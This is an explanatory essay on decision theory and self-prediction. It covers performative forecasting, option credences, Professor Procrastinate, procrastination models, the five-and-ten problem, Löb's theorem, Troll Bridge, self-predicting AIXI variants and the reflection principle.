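If there are only two outcomes, such as finishing or not finishing, and the forecast's influence has a known limit, we can design a scoring rule that makes the best report as accurate as we like. But the rule must penalise some errors far more than others. Suppose the chance of finishing changes by at most one percentage point for each point of change in the forecast, and we want the report to be within one point of the truth. Under the exponential rule that Oesterheld and colleagues propose, a small error near 2/3 is then penalised about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error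 near 1/2. They prove that any rule with this guarantee has a similar defect. With three outcomes, such as a clash-free timetable, a crude one or none, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, but constructed a simple class of rules that deters it in a model with audits.

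Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. A forecast is performatively stable if it earns the best score when we hold fixed the probabilities it brings about. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this is the same as being self-consistent. We can look for a stable forecast by training a model on the outcomes of its last forecasts, letting it forecast again, and repeating. With enough data, each round replaces p with f(p), like the repeated corrections that led from 0.9 to 0.6.

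When several credences are self-consistent, the starting credence determines which one this procedure reaches. If confidence helps, a model that starts at 0.5 or above ends at 0.9, and one that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a possible safety advantage, because the system doesn't select a self-fulfilling forecast to serve a goal. But the model can still end at the worse of the two credences. And if the chance of success drops abruptly as confidence rises, the model alternates between 0.2 and 0.9 indefinitely.

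An agent in that last position can still give two correct conditional forecasts. Its chance of finishing is 0.2 if it takes on the second school and 0.9 if it doesn't. Both figures hold whatever the agent believes, as long as its credence affects the outcome only through that choice. To combine them into a single credence, it would need a probability that it will take on the second school, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent should assign that probability while it is still deciding.

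## Can an agent assign a probability to an act that is up to it?

If the agent's credence that it will take on the second school is x, its overall credence that it will finish the first on time is 0.2x + 0.9(1 − x), which is 0.55 when x is 0.5. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), the philosopher Alan Hájek calls x an option credence, meaning a credence an agent has, while deliberating, about which of its present options it will take.

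Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later summed it up as deliberation crowding out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it doesn't give them any probabilities. The dispute is mainly about the strong thesis. Levi applies it only to the choice the agent is making now, so other people may assign probabilities to that choice, and the agent may assign them to its own later choices. The thesis therefore differs from the claim in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) that even someone with full information can't always predict what a free agent will do.

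If the strong thesis is right, the agent has to give up other credences too. Suppose it has a credence of 0.55 that it will finish the first school on time. Since it knows 0.2 and 0.9, the equation above makes x equal to 0.5. An agent without option credences therefore can't have a credence that it will finish on time while it is choosing. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. According to the strong thesis, he can't have a credence that she will be worried.

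### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi argue that the usual interpretation of a credence, as a fair price for a bet, makes no sense for the agent's own options.

Suppose the agent values leaving the second school alone at 9 units and taking it on at 5. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that costs 10 units and pays 15 if the agent takes on the school. With the ticket, taking on the school is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so the agent should buy the ticket and take on the school. If the ticket instead costs 4 and pays 6, taking on the school is worth only 7, and the agent should refuse the bet. Yet both tickets cost two thirds of the prize, so both would be good bets if the agent's credence that it will take on the school were above 2/3, and bad bets if it were below. The ticket prices and prizes are the same as in an example from Rabinowicz.

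Hájek sets out Spohn's argument roughly as follows:

1. The appeal of a bet on one's own act depends only on the difference between the prize and the price.
2. It therefore doesn't depend on the ratio of price to prize, so the agent has no fair betting rate for the act.
3. Credences are fair betting rates.
4. The agent therefore has no credence that it will do the act.

Levi's version starts from the option the agent prefers. Suppose a ticket pays 10 units if the agent leaves the second school alone. Even at a price of 9.90, buying the ticket and leaving the school alone is worth 9.10, which is better than 9. The agent should accept any price up to 10, so its betting rate is 1. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, continues from there:

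1. If credences are betting rates, the agent must be certain that it will choose the better option.
2. An act that the agent is certain it won't do is not an option for it.
3. The better act is therefore its only option, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.
4. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some options, so the agent should not have credences about them.

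Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that an agent might buy the 10-unit ticket and then leave the school alone, losing the price of the ticket. Spohn's argument leaves out this risk, so it seems to assume that the agent is certain it will do whatever is best. If the agent can also work out what is best, it will be certain of its choice, which even the weak thesis forbids. A repaired argument assumes only that the agent would probably take on the school if it bought the ticket. The offer then raises the agent's credence that it will take on the school, so the bet can't measure the credence it had before the offer.

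Rabinowicz accepts that the agent has no betting rate for its present options, but concludes that a credence need not be a betting rate. In Hájek's example of the difference, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep would keep him awake worrying. The philosopher James Joyce similarly replies to Levi that option credences are difficult to measure but not incoherent (quoted in Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*).

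Rabinowicz argues against Levi that a combination of acts can be worth doing when one of the acts, considered alone, is not. A motorist behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, buying the ticket and leaving the school alone may be the best combination, but an agent that doubts it will leave the school alone shouldn't pay 9.90 for the ticket. Levi answers that the agent controls both acts, so the combination is one of its options and there is no room for doubt. If Levi is right, the agent will pay up to 10 units however undecided it was before the offer. The price then reflects only the agent's preferences, which is a reason not to treat the price as a credence.

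Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could measure an option credence in principle. The agent agrees on a price for a ticket that pays 10 units if it leaves the school alone, and the other party later decides whether the agent must buy or sell the ticket. As long as the agent has no idea which it will be, the bet gives it no extra motive to choose either option. If its credence is 0.7, it loses 1 unit on average by selling at 6 or buying at 8. An agent that judges bets by their worst case will therefore accept only a price of 7, which matches its credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty about the other party is rare.

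Hájek's most useful reply is that deliberation takes time. An agent can be certain that it will choose the best option without yet knowing which option that is. Levi's argument started from values of 9 and 5, but a real agent has to calculate them, and until it does, either option might turn out better. A credence of 0.7 that it will leave the second school alone is then logical uncertainty about the result of its own calculation. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that an agent that already knew all the consequences of its beliefs would not need to deliberate. For an agent with limited computing time, this is a strong reason to reject the argument from betting.

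### Are option credences any use?

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on bets:

1. An agent chooses the act it likes best.
2. How much it likes an act depends on what it thinks would result and how much it likes those results.
3. The probability that it will do the act plays no part in either judgment.
4. Option credences therefore make no difference to its choice, and nobody could infer them from its choices, so there is no point in saying that it has them.

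Levi agrees. He doesn't claim that option credences are incoherent, only that in deliberation they are a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effects.

Joyce accepts much of this. According to the passages that Liu and Price quote, he thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." But he argues that option credences help explain how deliberation leads to action. As an agent comes to see one option as better, it becomes more confident that it will decide on it, and when it is certain, it has decided. Like the beliefs that Velleman identifies with intentions, these beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling, so the agent gains evidence for them as its confidence grows.

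Rabinowicz gives three replies. An agent may have had a credence about the choice before it started deliberating, based on its record. The record is still there, so unless the credence does harm, there is no reason to delete it. It may also save time, since an agent that thinks it very unlikely that it will choose an unattractive option can spend less effort examining it. That would help an agent with a deadline, but it carries a risk. An option that the agent expects to reject might have turned out best if the agent had examined it, and by skipping it the agent makes its own forecast come true. (An agent that can prove facts about its own choice faces a more serious form of this problem.)

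Finally, Rabinowicz replies that option credences sometimes affect which act looks best. In Death in Damascus, a man will die if he is in the same city as Death tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will go to the city it predicted. Its predictions are almost always right. If the man is 70% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should be about 70% confident that Death will be there, so staying in Damascus looks better. But as he becomes more inclined to stay, Damascus starts to look worse.

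The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process of this kind. As Hájek explains, the agent starts with credences about its options, calculates the expected value of each, and raises its credence in those with a higher expected value than its present mixture of options. It then repeats the calculation with the new credences. In the Damascus case, the man could end with a credence of 0.5 in each city, where neither looks better. Frank Arntzenius, who builds on Skyrms's work, holds that deliberation ends when the credences stop changing, even if they are nowhere near 0 or 1.

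Choices like the one in Damascus are unusual because the agent's choice is evidence about something that has already happened. In most choices, Spohn is right that an agent shouldn't use an option credence to compare its options, but the agent may need one for another purpose. Suppose the first school asks when to expect its timetable while the agent is still deciding about the second. The agent needs an option credence to calculate that its chance of finishing on time is 55%, a figure the school can use to plan.

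### Looking through the question

Hájek finds it odd that onlookers may assign probabilities to an agent's choice if the agent may not. The agent can use the same record of past choices and also knows its present inclinations, so it ought to be better placed to predict. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that people normally find out what they believe differently from how they find out what others believe. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather rather than examine your own mind for evidence of the belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to a question about the world. Liu and Price take their account of it from the philosopher Richard Moran.

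Liu and Price illustrate their view of choice with a story about a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He can answer the question about tomorrow by considering his habits. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest is still making up his mind, so he can answer either question, as the person responsible for the order, only by deciding. According to Liu and Price, deciding therefore takes the place of a forecast based on evidence, though the guest can still know what he will do because he has decided.

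Hájek also objects that the strong thesis makes credences disappear when deliberation begins and return when it ends, although a rational agent should change its credences only in response to evidence. Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler is guilty until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she walks round the garden thinking about it, she has not yet reached a new figure, and it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident. This describes a short pause fairly, but an agent with limited computing power is nearly always in the middle of some calculation and still needs credences to act on. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to supply credences before a calculation has finished.

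Liu and Price allow that a guest could carry a phone that predicts his breakfast order while he is choosing. They argue that the phone is not part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for the decision. In the timetable program, one routine could similarly forecast the program's choice from past cases while another compares the options. Rabinowicz describes a corresponding division in people between a part of the mind that forms credences and a part that chooses. The program can calculate the same things whether we say that it has an option credence or only that its forecasting routine does.

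### What is left of the dispute

Liu and Price think that much of the disagreement is about words. An agent has no credences about its present options if a credence is a willingness to bet, as it was for the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, but it obviously can have them if a credence can be any stored estimate of a probability. "Deliberation" is ambiguous too, since it may mean weighing reasons at one moment, or a process lasting days in which an agent forms a tentative plan, notes how likely it is to follow the plan, and thinks again. The use of "belief" also varies, as Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief and Ramsey would not have.

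Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free can legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this restates the main point of the crowding-out thesis. But whether an agent should ignore its record is a practical question as well as a terminological one, because ignoring it can lead to bad plans.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova (2016) takes an intermediate position, using an example from Berislav Marušić. She is thinking of running a marathon, which takes months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, she is sure to train, but a lottery gives her a 30% chance of a place in the race. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova argues that she herself should treat them differently, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win the lottery.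 If she simply bet against herself in both cases, she would be treating something under her control as if it were not.

She still thinks the record matters. A smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try alone during a stressful month and fail. The low success rate is a reason to find support and choose a better time. Deliberation "complicates" prediction, in Vavova's phrase, but does not rule it out.

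Vavova suggests two ways to make this precise. The runner might accept that the objective chance of success is 30% but be more confident than that, because success is up to her. This is hard to defend, since her earlier resolutions were up to her too and she broke most of them. Or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. That is more plausible, because a few past resolutions are a small sample and this one may differ from them. But weaker evidence means the true chance could be lower or higher than 30%, so it gives her no reason to expect a higher one.

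### Professor Procrastinate

The marathon runner's decision to enter depends on choices she will make months later. Levi allows her to have credences about those choices now. Ramsey agreed that people can ask whether they will be able to keep something up, but thought they could do so only by "dissociating" their future self, in effect treating it as someone else.

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case in which this matters. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. He could write it, but if he accepted he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, since if he declined the editor could ask somebody else.

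Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10 units, a review by somebody else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. Let q be the professor's credence that he would write the review if he accepted. The payoffs are the same as the timetable agent's, so he should accept if q is above the same threshold of 0.6. If q is 0.1, he should decline, because accepting is worth 1 unit on average and declining is worth 6.

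Jackson and Pargetter agree that he ought to decline. Their view is called actualism, because it judges an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best course open to him and only his own later choices would prevent it. They object that actualism lets him use a fault as an excuse, so that the lazier he is, the less he has to do. Actualists answer that if he accepts today, as possibilists advise, the editor will get no review.

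Actualism gives better advice about how to answer the editor, since whether the review gets written depends on what the professor will do, not on what he could do. If he declines, we can still criticise him for the laziness that would have kept him from writing it. But the possibilists are right that he shouldn't treat q like the chance of rain, because he may be able to raise it, for instance by asking the editor to demand a first page by Friday. If that raises q to 0.7, accepting is worth 7 units and he should accept. His low expectations may also be part of why he doesn't try, in which case more than one value of q could be self-consistent.

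### Promising against the evidence

If the professor accepts, he promises the editor a review. It seems that he can't promise sincerely unless he believes he will write it, and that he can't rationally believe this when his record suggests otherwise. The same problem affects anyone who vows to stay married for life or to give up smoking. Marušić discussed it in a 2013 article, *Promising against the Evidence*, and a 2015 book, *Evidence and Agency*. He argues that when an act is up to us, we can settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons for doing it rather than the evidence about whether we will. On his view, someone with good enough reasons can rationally believe that they will keep a difficult promise, and so can make it sincerely.

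This account explains why "I'll probably fail" is a strange thing to say while making a vow. It is less useful to the person who receives the promise. The editor should use the professor's record to decide whether to hold two pages for the review. A professor who knows he has written only one in ten of the reviews he promised should tell the editor, however firmly he intends to write this one. He could also promise something he is more likely to do, such as returning the book within a week if he hasn't started.

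Marušić's argument also applies only to what is up to the person making the promise. The timetable agent could promise to keep searching until step one million, but its reasons for wanting a clash-free timetable could not settle whether the search will find one by then.

### Planners who foresee their lapses

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied people who give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. They distinguished naive planners, who don't expect to have this bias later, from sophisticated planners, who know they will. In some cases this difference alone determines when a task gets done.

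Suppose a professor has agreed to write a book review within three weeks and must do all the work in a single week. The review will take 3 hours in week 1, while he remembers the book well, 5 hours in week 2, or 8 hours in week 3. In any week, he counts an hour of work in a later week as half an hour.

In week 2, writing the review would take 5 hours, while leaving it until week 3 would feel like 4 hours of work, so any professor with this bias would put it off. A naive professor doesn't foresee this, so in week 1 he expects to write the review in week 2. That feels like 2.5 hours of work, so he waits. A sophisticated professor knows that if he waits, he will end up working 8 hours in week 3. That feels like 4 hours, so he writes the review in week 1.

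| | Naive | Sophisticated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of writing in week 1 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| When he expects to write if he waits | Week 2 | Week 3 |
| How costly waiting feels in week 1 | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |
| When he finishes | Week 3 | Week 1 |
| Hours worked | 8 | 3 |

A professor needs only moderate doubt about himself to avoid the delay. Let r be the probability he assigns in week 1 to writing the review in week 2 if he waits. Waiting feels like half of 5r + 8(1 − r) hours, which is less than 3 only if r is above 2/3. If he put r at 60%, he would start at once, even though he would be badly overestimating his true chance, which is zero.

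Foreseeing a lapse can also make things worse. Suppose the professor has a voucher for one free afternoon, worth 3 units to him if he uses it in week 1, 5 in week 2 and 8 in week 3. He again counts anything in a later week at half its value. In week 2 he would use the voucher, because 5 is more than half of 8. The naive professor waits in week 1 because he expects to hold out for the 8 units, but he uses the voucher in week 2 and gets 5. The sophisticated professor knows he would use it in week 2, so waiting is worth only half of 5 to him. He uses the voucher immediately and gets 3.

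The sophisticated professor would do better if he could change what he will do in week 2. In week 1, an afternoon off in week 3 is worth 4 units to him, while using the voucher at once is worth 3. He would therefore give the voucher to a colleague who promised to keep it until week 3. The naive professor would see no need for this, because he already expects to wait.

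## What goes wrong when an agent proves facts about its own choice?

An agent with a copy of its own code could try to prove what would follow from each of its options, then choose the one with the best proven result. Such proofs can lead it to a bad choice even when every step is valid.

The usual example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. In the version from the LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent first spends some time searching for a proof that taking the 5 is better. It takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 otherwise.

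This code looks harmless, since taking the 5 isn't better. But suppose the agent counts a proof of the following statement, D, as a proof that it is:

"If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing."

In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If the agent takes the 5, it doesn't take the 10, so "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets a million dollars" would be true for the same reason. Logicians call such statements vacuously true. So if the agent found a proof of D and acted on it, D would be true and the proof would be valid. People who study the problem call such a proof spurious because it is still a bad guide to action.

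This shows only that a proof of D would be consistent with the facts. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem explains why the proof exists.

### Löb's theorem

Write □S for "S is provable". We might expect a theory of arithmetic to prove □S → S for every sentence S, since this only says that whatever the theory proves is true. Löb's theorem states that a sufficiently strong theory proves □S → S only if it already proves S. For example, a consistent theory can't prove "if 1+1=3 is provable, then 1+1=3", because it would then also prove 1+1=3. (The theorem is also an obstacle for an agent that wants to justify trusting a successor.)

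The proof uses three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out for arithmetic:

- If the theory proves A, it also proves □A.
- The theory proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- The theory proves that if A is provable, then □A is provable.

It also uses a sentence L that amounts to "If this sentence is provable, then S." Arithmetic can express such sentences, so the theory proves that L is equivalent to □L → S. Now suppose the theory proves □S → S.

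1. If L is provable, then □L → S is provable, because it is equivalent to L. □L is provable too, and together they give a proof of S. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □L → □S.
2. Combining this with □S → S, the theory proves □L → S.
3. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L.
4. It therefore proves □L, and by step 2 it proves S.

### Why the agent takes the five dollars

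The agent can use its own code to establish "if D is provable, then D":

1. Suppose there is a proof of D.
2. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the 5.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of D is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of D is vacuously true.
5. Therefore D is true.

By Löb's theorem, D is then provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

*Issue with the 5 10 problem*, a question on LessWrong, challenges step 2. If "provable" means that a proof of some length exists, an agent with a limited search might not find it. If it means that the agent's own search finds a proof, step 2 is correct, but the usual form of Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length.

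This is a gap in the short argument, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources. It applies once the limit on the length of proofs is large enough. An agent with a very short search is safe only because its search stops before that point. The timetable agent, for instance, has a budget of a million steps, so it could not search by listing every string of symbols and checking which are proofs. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million strings of length five alone.

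Critch also shows that the same kind of reasoning can help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so they get 2 each.

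The trouble in the five-and-ten problem therefore comes from how the agent uses the proofs it finds. In *Pitfalls with proofs*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that an agent is already vulnerable if it will do X whenever it finds a proof that it will do X. Löb's theorem supports this, because an agent that can prove "if it is provable that I do X, then I do X" can also prove that it does X, however bad X is.

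A programmer could let the agent act on the first proof it finds that one bill is better than the other. The ordinary proof that 10 dollars is more than 5 is very short, so the agent would probably find it first. In a more complicated problem, a spurious proof might be shorter than the ordinary one.

The agent is safer if it acts only on proofs about the act it then takes. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking a certain bill yields at least 10 dollars, and takes that bill if it finds such a proof. If it found one for the 5-dollar bill, it would take that bill and get only 5 dollars, so the proved statement would be false. A sound theory, which proves only true statements, therefore contains no such proof. But this method requires a proof that the chosen option will reach a set amount. At step 800,000 the timetable agent usually can't prove that carrying on will succeed, so it needs a credence.

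### Acting against a proof

Another repair stops the agent from proving that it will reject an option. Before doing anything else, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take the 5 or that it won't take the 10. If it finds one, it immediately takes the option the proof rules out. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe.

The agent knows that anyone who takes the 10-dollar bill gets 10 dollars. If it could prove D, it could therefore prove in a few more lines that it doesn't take the 10. Under the new rule it would then take the 10, and D would be false. So if the agent's theory is sound and this first search is long enough, it finds no proof of D and takes the 10.

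Under this rule, the agent can't know some simple facts about itself. Suppose the school wants a guarantee that the timetable agent will never delete its staff records. An outsider with a stronger theory might prove this, but the agent must not find the proof, because the rule would then make it delete the records. It would also delete them if someone had entered a false statement in its data that implied the records were safe. The rule applies only to proofs, so it doesn't affect an agent that is 99.9999% sure it won't take the 10 but hasn't proved it.

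### When the agent is nearly certain

An agent that uses credences instead of proofs can have a similar problem. Its credence that B will happen if it does A is normally its conditional probability,

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If an agent is certain that it won't do A, calculating the probability of an outcome given A means dividing 0 by 0. The agent's other credences then don't constrain what it believes would follow from A. Some philosophers would avoid this by denying that a deliberating agent has credences about its options, but then the agent can't use these conditional probabilities either.

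If the agent gives taking the 10 any positive probability, and is certain that taking it yields 10 dollars, the formula gives the right answer. The agent may still choose wrongly if it has to learn what the options are worth. Suppose the bills are in closed envelopes, and the agent has opened only the first, which always contains 5 dollars. It assigns probability 0.0009 to opening the second and finding nothing, and 0.0001 to opening it and finding 10 dollars. It therefore expects 1 dollar if it opens the second envelope, so it opens the first again and learns nothing that could correct this estimate.

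Forced exploration prevents this by making the agent choose at random now and then. If it does so in 1% of rounds, it will soon discover the 10 dollars. From then on, exploration costs it 5 dollars in about one round in 200, or 2.5 cents a round. Exploration does much more harm if a mistake is permanent. For example, a timetable agent that tries every command at random will eventually delete the staff records. An action may also have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it deliberately.

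### Troll Bridge

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski described a decision problem called Troll Bridge and credited the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 units if it crosses a bridge safely and nothing if it stays put. A troll under the bridge can see how the agent reasons. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10 units.

Suppose first that the troll counts random exploration as a bad reason. An agent that explores on 1% of 10,000 visits, and crosses on half of those, makes about 50 random crossings. The troll blows up the bridge every time, so the agent concludes that crossing is worth −10 and never crosses deliberately, even though a deliberate crossing would have been safe. If the agent records random and deliberate crossings separately, it avoids the false conclusion, but it has no data on deliberate crossings.

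In the version without exploration, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and the theory it reasons with is inconsistent. The theory is ordinary arithmetic. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, crossing is safe. The agent crosses only if its expected value, given that it crosses, is above zero, and it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved. Let B be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

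1. Suppose B is provable. Crossing then has an expected value of −10, so the agent should stay.
2. If it crosses anyway, its theory must also have proved something that contradicts this, so the theory is inconsistent.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so B is true.
4. Therefore, if B is provable, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, B is provable, and the agent never crosses. Playing chicken doesn't help, because an agent that crossed after proving that it wouldn't would also have an inconsistent theory.

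The agent loses 10 units by treating its choice as evidence about whether arithmetic is consistent, which its choice can't affect. Crossing would be a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong, but only because the agent refuses to cross, so this doesn't justify the refusal.

An agent could avoid this by evaluating crossing with a counterfactual that isn't based on proof. It would keep its beliefs about arithmetic fixed, change only its act, and work out the result, which is 10 units. The same method solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent puts "10" in place of its own choice in the payout rule and gets 10 dollars.

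When an agent considers a different choice, it must decide what else to keep fixed, which is difficult. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it keeps the copy's choice fixed, defecting always looks 1 unit better, so both defect and get 1 each. If it lets the copy's choice change with its own, both cooperate and get 2 each. Arguably, the agent should let the copy's choice change but keep the consistency of arithmetic fixed, even though both are facts about what follows from known rules. No generally accepted theory specifies which of these facts an agent should let change.

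### Agents that predict their own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional probabilities, but designs the agent so that it never assigns zero probability to any of its own acts. The paper starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the acts with the highest expected reward. It treats its acts as coming from outside the environment and doesn't predict them.

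Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes". A universe λ assigns probabilities to whole histories of alternating acts and observations, so it includes the agent. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ), and its forecast ρ is the weighted average of the universes' probabilities. After a history h, the agent's credence that its next act will be a is ρ(a | h), which Meulemans and colleagues call the self-model. Its credence that it will observe e after doing a is ρ(e | h, a).

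An agent that plans its whole future compares its options using only ρ(e | h, a). This agrees with Spohn's view that the probability of an act shouldn't count for or against it. But the agent's acts still affect its beliefs, because it updates the weight of every universe on the act:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Universes in which the act was likely gain weight, so an act can be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents.

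Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two identical agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Cooperating is 1 unit better than defecting if the other player is a copy and 1 unit worse if not, so an agent should cooperate when it assigns a probability above one half to the other player being a copy.

Suppose each agent starts with credence 0.3 that the other is a copy, and that an independent player would have an even chance of defecting in each of the first two rounds. Both agents defect in round one. A copy was certain to do so, so the credence rises to 0.46. After they both defect again it is 0.63, and from round three both cooperate. But if their starting credence is too low, they defect forever. If an independent player has a 0.1 chance of always defecting, the starting credence has to be above about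 0.09 for the agents to eventually cooperate.

### What a positive probability leaves unsolved

Meulemans and colleagues assume that ρ gives every possible history and act a positive probability, so that the conditional probabilities are defined. They call this a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy the assumption. It prevents the five-and-ten problem when the agent knows what the bills are worth, but it does so by ruling out the certainty that caused the problem.

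If the agent doesn't know the rewards, it can still hold what Meulemans and colleagues call a dogmatic belief, for example that any change in its behaviour would be a catastrophe. It then never makes the change, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. They prove that for any environment and any deterministic way of behaving, such as always opening the envelope with 5 dollars, there are beliefs that make the behaviour look optimal and that no observation contradicts.

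An agent that always acts the same way may also become certain, in the limit, that it will never do anything else. Probabilities conditional on its other acts are then undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them by using a sequence of beliefs in which those acts have ever smaller positive probabilities ε. To support cooperation with a copy, they give "both cooperate" a probability of 1 − ε and "both defect" a probability of ε. The agent then believes that if it defected, its copy would too, however small ε becomes.

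But we can do the same with the envelopes, giving "open the first and find 5 dollars" a probability of 1 − ε and "open the second and find nothing" a probability of ε. This supports the bad choice just as well. The limit alone doesn't determine which series the agent should use. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need robust exploration, and note that the ordinary Bayesian motive to gather useful information is often too weak to overcome dogmatic beliefs.

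Troll Bridge also remains a problem for agents of this kind. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.999 to universes in which it never crosses and 0.001 to one in which it acts at random. When it considers crossing, it updates on the assumption that it crosses, which shifts all the weight to the random universe. If the troll blows up the bridge in that universe, the agent expects crossing to be disastrous, even though a deliberate crossing might be safe.

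### Earlier self-predicting versions of AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its own behaviour and another about the environment, so it learns only about itself from its own actions. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter described in 2025, uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. But its hypotheses are all computable in a certain weak sense, and its own behaviour isn't, so none of them describes that behaviour correctly.

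| Agent | Predicts its own acts | Its acts are evidence about the world | Its hypotheses include itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | No | No | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | No | Yes, with a suitable oracle |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedded AIXI (Meulemans and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable oracle |

Meulemans and colleagues include the agent among its own hypotheses by using reflective oracles or a new oracle that answers questions about ρ. Both kinds of oracle sometimes answer at random. They prove that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's forecasts of its acts and observations almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. No actual computer could run these agents, so the result doesn't give an agent with a deadline a way to predict itself.

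Accurate self-prediction also doesn't guarantee good choices. Self-AIXI plans only its next action and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain conditions it eventually acts as well as an agent that plans its whole future, and they conjectured that these conditions hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by showing that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is an environment and a measure of how simple hypotheses are with which an agent planning that far ahead doesn't converge to the best behaviour.

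An agent can get stuck because of a false prediction about itself. Suppose it can spend 1 unit today preparing a task that will earn it 5 units tomorrow if it finishes. Its self-model wrongly predicts that it wouldn't finish, so preparing looks like a loss of 1 unit and it never prepares. The agent therefore never tests the false prediction, and the self-model correctly predicts everything the agent does. An agent that plans two steps ahead would avoid this problem, but it would get stuck in the same way on a task that needs two days of preparation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent approaches the best behaviour, judged by its own beliefs, if it keeps increasing the number of steps it plans.

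## Should an agent trust what it will believe later?

A planning agent uses its self-model to predict what it will do, but it can also try to predict what it will believe. If the timetable agent at step 10 could foresee the better-informed credence it will have at step 800,000, it seems it should adopt that credence immediately.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this idea into a rule, the reflection principle, or Reflection for short. Write P₀ for an agent's credences now and P₁ for its credences at some later time. For any claim A and any number r, Reflection requires that

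P₀(A given P₁(A) = r) = r.

In words, your credence in A now, on the assumption that your later credence in A will be r, should be r.

Let A be the claim that the search will find a clash-free timetable by step one million if the agent carries on. (Without the "if", a low credence at step 800,000 would make the claim false, because the agent would then switch.) Suppose the agent thinks at step 10 that its credence in A at step 800,000 will be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance. Reflection then gives

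P₀(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

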